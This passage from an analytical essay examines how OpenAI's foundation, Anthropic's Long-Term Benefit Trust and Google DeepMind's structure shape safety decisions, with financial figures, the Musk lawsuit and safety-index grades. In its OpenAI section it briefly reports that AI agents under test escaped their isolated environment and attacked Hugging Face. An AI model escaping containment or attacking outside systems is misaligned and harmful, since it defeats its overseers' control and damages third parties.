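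The argument about timing is a good one. OpenAI has not published the total that investors and staff could have earned under the caps, but suppose it was $1 trillion. If the company were worth $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, whereas the foundation's 26 per cent stake would be worth $208 billion. If it were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, and the stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. On these figures, ignoring the right to extra shares, the foundation does better with the stake unless OpenAI becomes worth more than about $1.35 trillion.

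The foundation gave up part of a potentially enormous but uncertain sum in return for a large stake now. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed to investors and staff. The exchange looks worse for the public if that expectation was right.

It also changed what the foundation gains from the company's everyday decisions. In the example, the nonprofit had no financial interest in raising the company's value from $500 billion to $600 billion. With a 26 per cent stake, it gains $26 billion from that increase. The foundation now benefits, like the other shareholders, when the company's value rises, which is why Eldar and Ørberg see a shift toward an income-generating for-profit.

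At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to further shares, with the rights making up $26.8 billion of the total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If its shares fell 1 per cent in value, the foundation would lose about $1.4 billion. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held.

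The foundation had held the new shares for only two months by then, so the comparison is a little unfair. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year. By December it had approved commitments of that size and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. Even $1 billion is only 0.6 per cent of its holdings. A foundation that spends so little of its wealth has little practical need for a higher share price, and its directors could afford to give up a great deal for safety. They may see it differently if they take the plans for the other $24 billion seriously.

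American law requires most private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their investment assets a year and limits their stakes in businesses. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why OpenAI's foundation still qualifies as a public charity. Because neither rule applies, the foundation can keep control of the company, but no law forces it to give more in grants when the company's share price rises.

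### The first year under the new terms

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published for the first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", but it means the nine have to supervise decisions they made as company directors. A similar overlap had bad results at Danish savings banks.

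The two directors who serve only the foundation are Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. The critics think OpenAI timed the appointment to improve its image after a security incident that summer. Christiano's expertise could still matter. Weiss warns that outside directors usually know less than founders about a startup's technology, but Christiano once led safety research at OpenAI. Even so, he and Kolter are only two of eleven directors, so they need support from others to win a vote.

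The foundation has also had very few staff. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 lists one employee at the nonprofit that controlled the business. The foundation has since begun hiring people to make grants, but they do not review AI models.

There is no well-documented case of the safety committee stopping or delaying a release. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings were confidential. The lack of a public case proves little, because staff who expect a refusal may fix a model before the committee sees it, and a committee that never refuses anything would leave the same public record. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often the committee demands changes and what they cost.

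Some of OpenAI's directors and executives have financial interests that neither a profit cap nor the foundation's control removes. The critics cite OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Altman also has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. The critics call these arrangements self-dealing, and a committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation.

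Weiss points out that deals involving a conflict of interest can weaken a profit cap even at a fair price. A person with shares in a chip supplier gains when OpenAI buys more chips, so they have a reason to favour rapid expansion even without owning OpenAI stock. Such a conflict does not show that OpenAI paid too much.

The critics count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved, including the Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks. OpenAI dissolved two of them in 2024, when the capped-profit structure was still in place, so the new terms cannot explain all four closures. Soon after the Preparedness team closed, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that the state had sued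 OpenAI over its safeguards. The memorandum had not prevented the attack, but it had left the state free to act.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests first. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

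Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. The dispute matters for the foundation's control because a committee of part-time directors depends on employees to tell it about problems. The researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, the committee could keep all its legal powers but hear about fewer of the problems that call for using them.

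### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit produced the most detailed public evidence about the founders' motives. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, and added Microsoft that November. He argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity to which he gave $38 million into an $800 billion business. He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed a trial after finding "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances that they would keep the nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026).

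Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman told the jury Musk had demanded control and stopped paying when they refused. Musk said he left after the others decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. His lawyers produced a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

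Each side had a reason to make the other look greedy, and Musk by then owned a competing AI company. But in both accounts, the founders were bargaining over control and shares of a future business while OpenAI was still a pure charity. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, nonprofit status restrains a founder only if the founder can't later convert the organisation and collect the gains. Within three years of starting OpenAI, its founders could already see a way to do both.

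The same evidence does not show that they wanted only money. Brockman's remark about morality suggests that he took the original promise seriously enough to worry about breaking it. People can want to benefit humanity, run the company that does so and become rich, all at once. Testimony about what they felt in 2017 is not enough to determine which aim they would put first when a large profit is at stake.

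On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. His claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust had a three-year time limit, so the harm had to have occurred after August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was complete only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, in a deal that he said removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had openly created the for-profit company in 2019.

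The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had promised to remain a charity or broken such a promise. OpenAI's lawyer called the verdict substantive because it supported his claim that Musk had saved the complaint to use against a competitor. The verdict may be evidence of Musk's reasons for suing, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about OpenAI.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he won on timing, that would probably only reopen the question of whether OpenAI broke a promise. A July headline in International Business Times about an appeal refers to a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

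### The planned share listing

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, more than 2,000 times what the charity had spent in 2018. In June it confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?*. Reuters and others had reported that it might seek a valuation of up to $1 trillion and list as early as September. In the autumn, the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, still described it as on its way to a listing.

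That filing would have been difficult under the old structure. OpenAI lost about $39 billion in 2025, according to audited figures reported by the *Financial Times* in 2026. A source told the newspaper that roughly $30 billion of the loss came from accounting for investors' unusual rights, which they had held in place of shares. Accountants treated these rights as a debt, which grew as the rights rose in value. Ordinary stock removes that problem and makes the company easier to value, as OpenAI's leaders had argued.

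Public shareholders would not elect OpenAI's directors unless the foundation agreed to change the rules. They could still influence the company through the share price, which would affect employees' wealth and the cost of raising more money. The foundation would also see the value of its stake change every day.

A listing could also make the foundation more independent of the company. It could gradually sell shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere while keeping the special stock that lets it choose the directors. If it sold nine-tenths of its stake, a fall in OpenAI's share price would cost it a tenth as much as before. Hershey's trustees also wanted to diversify, but they would have had to sell control to do it. Whether OpenAI's foundation diversifies will show how much it values its independence over further gains in the stock.

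## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

OpenAI's foundation could become more independent of the company by selling shares. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors and have no shares to sell. But the founders and employees who run Anthropic own a great deal of its stock.

### How the trust works

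The founders wrote an early version of the trust into the documents for Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Anthropic spent the next two years revising the plan and looking for trustees. In 2023 it created a class of stock, Class T, that only the trust can hold. This stock generally has no vote on ordinary stockholder matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some directors.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the trust now elects four of the seven directors and other stockholders elect three. Filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval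 has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own.

The trustees have been slow to use this power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the last step of the original schedule to November 2024. The trust's choices became a majority of the board only in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined, according to Anthropic's announcement. Another director chosen by the trust resigned in May. The seat was still empty in October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. For about five months, then, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie between them unless he had a conflict of interest.

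The trust has five seats, and trustees serve renewable one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first group, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. They must consult the directors and the chief executive about each appointment. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four current trustees: Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the heads of a health charity and a security think tank. A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive.

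Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee who owns no shares can still have a financial interest in the company, because they may hope for a well-paid job there. The competing managers in the German experiment similarly hoped for another round of work. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic for this reason, but a waiting period between the two roles would leave less room for suspicion.

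The trustees' expertise may be a bigger problem. The first five included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. None of the current four made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

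Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. loops presumes that the notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but most of the powers that other accounts describe are less direct. For example, NDTV Profit explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

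### Who can overrule the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third way a "failsafe" and made the required majority rise as the trust gained power. Under an older charter, one version of the failsafe required 85 per cent of the voting power from November 2025, while another depended on the founders' voting stock and had a 75 per cent threshold.

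People who have studied the failsafe disagree about whether it is a strength. The forum essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats it as a reason to doubt that the trust has any real power. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's partly because of it. The failsafe could influence trustees even if nobody ever used it, because they may avoid a fight in which they expect to lose their powers. A threshold of 85 per cent makes this less likely, since stockholders with just over 15 per cent of the votes could protect the trustees' powers by withholding their votes.

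By thezvi's reading of the filing for the 2026 listing, the founders can now overrule the trust if employees agree. Employees received Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

If this reading is right, the people who run the company and work there have the most power over the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overturn a decision by the people guarding its mission, whereas Anthropic's staff would only need to vote.

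### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its founders raised $107.3 billion at $83 a share, including a private sale to business partners. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

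| Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| The seven founders, through one share (Class F) | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the other three directors | None from this share |
| Public and other ordinary stockholders (Class A) | 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | None on general matters | Yes |
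| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Limited matters only | None from these shares |

The founders' share keeps 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so Amodei doesn't control it alone. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the ordinary stockholders' votes. Libnanews reports that the arrangement begins to end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes back the share without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to elect directors.

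Public stockholders therefore can't elect any director against the founders' wishes, even if they all vote together. Anthropic also warns them in the filing that it may make decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

This offers some protection against the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described, in which scattered stockholders sell to a harmful bidder. A bidder who bought every public share in Anthropic would still not have a majority of the general vote or be able to choose most of the board. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company told investors its structure could make an unwanted takeover more difficult.

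But a structure that protects the founders from stockholders also leaves them free to pursue whatever they want. The seven founders' holdings listed by Financial Express total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the listing price, these are worth about $140 billion, or roughly 9 per cent of the company. The listing weakened outside investors' control but gave more formal power to the founders, who gain or lose enormous sums when the share price moves.

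### Spending commitments and two kinds of loss

Suppliers also have influence over Anthropic through its spending commitments, even though most of their shares carry no general vote. Zinner puts those commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Earlier reports gave lower figures, partly because some counted only certain contracts. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, found about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements in a draft of the filing. Anthropic can't cancel most of those agreements, and it promised to pay for some of the largest "regardless of actual usage".

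About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year after September 2026. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and kept about $117 billion from the share sale. Ignoring what it earned or spent in between, it had almost $250 billion, which is more than three times the first year's commitments but little more than a quarter of the total.

The company can therefore easily afford a short delay for safety. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If it postponed a model for three months and lost a fifth of a quarter's revenue, it would forgo about $3.4 billion. A halt of several years would be much harder, because it would still have to pay its bills. Over the long run, Anthropic's contracts may limit how much safety it can choose, much as the investors' minimum profit did in the worked example, whoever elects its directors.

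Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own its stock. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent, and Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD bought shares in the private sale. This makes them superstakeholders, in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's term. Their contracts specify, for example, when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

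Anthropic's reported losses do not show that the company has sacrificed a fortune for its mission. In the first half of 2026 it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but its operating loss, which measures the business itself, was only $693 million, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. As at OpenAI, most of the difference comes from financing that accountants treat as a debt. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that can later convert into shares. If those shares become worth $5 billion, the accounts show a $4 billion loss, although the company has paid nothing extra.

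Changes of this kind accounted for $72.4 billion of the net loss. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The year before, it had an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. None of these figures measures the cost of the mission, because a company without one would also have paid for computing power and staff, and its notes would also have risen in value.

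### Shares promised to charity

Each founder holds shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price, and will have about $4 billion left after giving away the promised 80 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in the share price adds about $200 million to each founder's holding, of which $40 million is for the founder and $160 million for charity.

Whether the pledge weakens a founder's interest in the share price depends on how much the founder cares about the gift. Suppose a founder gives away a fraction *g* of every dollar, and values a dollar given to charity as much as *a* dollars kept. An extra dollar of share value is then worth

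(1 − g) + g × a

to the founder. With *g* at 0.8, a founder who cares nothing for the charity values the extra dollar at 20 cents. One who thinks a donated dollar is half as good as a dollar kept values it at 60 cents. If the two are equally good, the pledge changes nothing. If a donated dollar is worth one and a half times as much, because it could save lives and the founder is already rich, the extra dollar is worth $1.40. This founder wants a high share price more than someone who plans to keep everything.

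The last case is plausible for people who have chosen to give away most of a fortune. Another $40 million makes little difference to the life of someone with $4 billion, but $160 million could pay for a large health programme. A pledge is evidence that a founder isn't greedy, but weaker evidence that the founder will be indifferent to profit. It also gives the founder a reason to compare the good the money would do with the harm the company might cause. A founder who plans to fund work on AI safety, for example, has little reason to earn the money by releasing a model that makes AI more dangerous.

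The charities that already hold Anthropic stock get little control from it, because Amodei votes the donor-advised funds' shares, which are worth around $380 million at the listing price. Anthropic has also said that it will put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Those shares won't be voted, according to thezvi. The fund will make grants and may support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs to automation.

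These funds will have more to give away if Anthropic becomes more valuable, but they can't restrain it. Employees who pledge shares, by contrast, get Class E votes and so a say in whether the founders can overrule the trust. This favours the employees most willing to give money away. They might defend the trust because they believe in the mission, or oppose it if its decisions threatened the value of their gifts.

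### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic said then that it had been wary of demonstrating new capabilities and was releasing Claude because the gap between its model and other publicly available models had narrowed.

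Because of the delay, Anthropic may have lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. But the founders couldn't have known in mid-2022 how much such a product would be worth, so they may have expected to give up much less. Anthropic was also a small company. By April 2022 it had raised $704 million in its two main funding rounds, based on figures in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*.

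The trust cannot explain this decision, because the trust did not yet exist in its present form and its predecessor was not due to elect a director until 2023. The founders' beliefs are the best explanation. Commercial interest seems a weaker one, although a young company might also have wanted more time to improve an unreliable product. Anthropic held back while a release might have sped up its rivals, and ended the delay once they had moved anyway.

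### The revised scaling policy

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, published in 2023, sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. It originally committed Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with a weaker one. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to reporting regularly on the risks of its models.

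Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be no safer. In the worked example, this means *b*, the value of an extra unit of safety, had fallen, so a company that cared only about the mission would accept less delay. But *k*, the scale of profit, had risen. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. A company that cared partly about money would have changed the policy in the same direction even if a pause were as valuable as before.

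This is one of the few cases in which outsiders could watch what happened to an AI company's costly promise as the cost of keeping it grew. The promise did not last, which counts against the claim that Anthropic's structure keeps its decisions from following profit, although it doesn't prove that profit was the reason. The people who judged that pausing alone would do little good also owned shares that a pause might have made less valuable, so they had a motive to believe it.

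The trust had a chance to object, because Anthropic's earlier rules required the board to approve changes to the policy in consultation with the trustees. *The Filing*, a critical essay on thesythesis.ai, points out that the trust stayed silent. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have objected in private and lost, since the trust's appointees did not yet make up a majority of the board. The founders' judgment about competition probably explains the revision best, though commercial interest also favored it.

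The new policy does give the trustees the right to ask for an outside review of the risk reports, which could help them discover problems that the company has missed or played down. Still, a promise to report a risk costs the company much less to keep than a promise to stop.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic refused a demand from the American military, one of its most powerful customers. The military was using Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million and wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

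Officials had threatened penalties before Anthropic gave its final answer. President Trump then said he was directing the government to stop working with the company, and the Pentagon said it would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic. If he had been able to enforce this, Anthropic could have lost large customers and the companies that supply its computing power, a much greater loss than the contract.

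Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to provide AI for classified military work. It accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful uses but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added more explicit language about surveillance. OpenAI argued that it had kept similar limits and could enforce them through technical safeguards and its own staff. Anthropic did not think existing law was enough to prevent the uses it objected to.

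Anthropic sued in March 2026, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The San Francisco court ruled on 27 August that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

The refusal did no lasting damage to Anthropic's growth. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Some customers and employees may have admired the company for refusing. But the refusal is still the best evidence that Anthropic will risk a large loss for a principle, because in February it faced a serious threat from the government, and nobody could be sure that a court would intervene or that the publicity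 would help.

The refusal is weaker evidence that the trust made the difference. Amodei announced it and defended it in public, and *The Filing* notes no intervention by the trustees. The founders' beliefs explain the decision well. Their secure position may have helped, since neither the trust nor investors with ordinary stock were likely to remove Amodei over it. Commercial interest could explain part of the decision, because misuse of Claude might have driven away other customers. But a company that cared only about profit would probably have looked harder for a compromise like OpenAI's.

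OpenAI's foundation also has a duty to put safety first, so having a body that guards the mission didn't determine how a company responded. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation have different financial interests, but so do the two chief executives, and the companies also disagreed about which safeguards would work. We can't tell from one dispute which of these differences led the companies to respond differently.

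### Growth and fundraising

Anthropic's decisions about money look more like those of an ordinary company. It took billions from Amazon and Google in 2023 and 2024. In the largest listing ever, it sold 956 million shares, up from the 801 million it first offered, at a price above the advertised range. The founders sold another 23.6 million for almost $2 billion.

Commercial interest is enough to explain all of this, but so is the founders' belief that their safety work depends on commercial success. If they are right, almost any profitable investment also serves the mission, so these choices are weak evidence of whether profit or the mission matters more to them.

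Investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, despite the warning about decisions that might hurt returns. They would hardly have done so if they had expected the trustees to stop the company from making money, though they may have accepted a somewhat lower expected profit, or paid less than they would have for the same business without the trust. Venture capitalists who back public benefit corporations show similar confidence.

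### The trust's record so far

No public record shows the trust opposing Anthropic's founders on a major decision. Sarah Kreps has said that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, which implies that the trust has yet to face it. In the Pentagon dispute, the founders chose the costly option themselves, so the trustees did not have to force it on them.

This is unsurprising given Anthropic's own account. In 2023 it said it created the trust mainly for extreme events, such as a rush to be first to market with a model before checking it for catastrophic risks. It called the trust an experiment and was not ready to recommend it to others. Anthropic has since said that the trustees' work includes advising the board and leadership. Such advice can change a decision without leaving any public trace, especially if the founders respect the trustees.

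But the scaling policy was about catastrophic risk, so the decision to weaken it falls within the work Anthropic gave the trust. The trustees could make their role easier to judge by publishing their reasons for accepting the change, or any conditions they attached. Anthropic could also help by publishing the trust agreement, as loops urged shortly before the company filed to go public.

The next conflict could be over the pace of AI development. From the filing, thezvi concludes that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt other measures to slow the most advanced AI only if the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also describes using AI to improve AI as central to its business and warns that it could fall behind otherwise. If the trustees decided that this was too dangerous, they could look for directors willing to have Anthropic slow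 down alone. The founders could not outvote those directors through their special share, but together with employees they might be able to take away the trust's power to elect directors.

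## Comparing the conduct of AI companies with different structures

Anthropic's trustees and founders have never publicly disagreed about a major decision, so we can learn little from the company's history about what the trust adds. Another approach is to compare companies that have a mission guardian with companies that don't. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary corporation. All three say they want to benefit humanity.

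Lévesque compares each company's structure with its conduct and concludes that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", choosing money over mission when the two conflict. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of training and running AI, which means companies have to keep raising funds whatever their legal form. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Google, which can pay for much of its AI work from advertising. If Google also follows the market, the reason is more likely to be pressure from shareholders and competitors than a shortage of cash.

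The best support for Lévesque's conclusion comes from promises that became expensive to keep. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also reversed their bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI has a controlling foundation and the other two belong to ordinary corporations, so neither the trust nor the foundation kept these promises in place.

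But the claim that companies settle *any* tension in favour of money is too strong. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it put far more than one contract at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) takes the dispute as a sign that structure may shape how companies balance profit, safety and national security. But OpenAI also has a mission guardian and accepted the Pentagon's wording, which weakens that view. Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the report, makes the more modest claim that structure alone doesn't force a company to live up to its mission, which fits both companies.

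The choice of companies also favours Lévesque's conclusion. All three are leaders in an industry where staying ahead costs billions. A developer that had given up most of its growth for its mission would probably have fallen behind and been left out of the comparison.

### Safety grades and legal structure

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The Institute organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted the grades to points, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged them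 within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

| Company | Structure | Overall grade | Score | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Ordinary for-profit company | D- | 0.88 | F |
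| Alibaba Cloud | Part of an ordinary corporation | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation; a benefit corporation until 2024 | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary for-profit company | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary for-profit company | F | 0.33 | F |

The two companies with mission guardians, Anthropic and OpenAI, took the top two places. If structure had nothing to do with the grades, that would happen by chance once in 36 times, or once in ten among the five American-owned companies alone. These odds are calculated as if the two companies were unrelated, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought many of its ideas with them.

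Part of the result is circular, because one of the indicators is whether a company has "enforceable commitments that prioritize safety over profit incentives". A company with a trust therefore gets some credit for having one, however the company behaves. The effect is probably small. Structure is one of four governance indicators, and governance is one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the four indicators equally, raising a company from F to A on structure would add only 0.17 to its overall score. Without the governance domain, the scores are about 2.6 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI, 2.1 for Google DeepMind and 1.3 for Meta, and the order is unchanged.

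A larger problem is that the grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety. One indicator gives credit for answering the Institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it and took the bottom four places.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the grading framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, as do the three Chinese companies in the lower half of the ranking. A newer tracker, described in Sean Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), compares how models act when they work as autonomous agents. It found large differences, with open models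 doing worst, which suggests that openness matters for behaviour too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives away its leading models, so a gap between open and closed models could easily be mistaken for a gap between legal structures.

High grades also don't show that a company gave up any profit. In its summary of the Index, the Future of Life Institute says competition may reward profits over safety and that it publishes the grades to create reputational pressure for safety. If that pressure works, an ordinary profit-seeking company will want a good grade too.

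### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google DeepMind came third without any mission guardian above it. It publishes a great deal of safety research, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with strong watermarking of AI-generated material and with extending its safety framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor (2024) points out that DeepMind made AlphaFold2, its model for predicting protein shapes, freely available but holds patents and keeps the final say over how people use the technology. Google can afford to give such work away, and doing so also brings it prestige and helps it attract scientists.

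Google DeepMind lacks an independent body with clear power to stop a release. The Institute could not establish who inside the company can halt one without its executives' agreement. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee has that power, at least formally.

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to limit Google's control over their technology. When Google bought their London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman obtained promises that Google would keep the technology out of military use and set up an ethics board. After Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, the founders began to negotiate for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that their ideas had included a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind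 they hoped to build.

Google ended the talks about making DeepMind more independent, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021. Instead, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of the laboratory's work. DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because they had already sold control, and an independent DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers. The laboratory lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, planned for a trust from their first funding round, when investors who disliked the idea could decline to invest.

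Commercial pressure on DeepMind grew after the success of ChatGPT. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and gave the combined laboratory the job of building Google's leading models. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some research papers so that competitors could not use them. A laboratory whose incentives tracked profit would likely publish less as its research became more valuable, but a laboratory may also delay a paper to prevent misuse.

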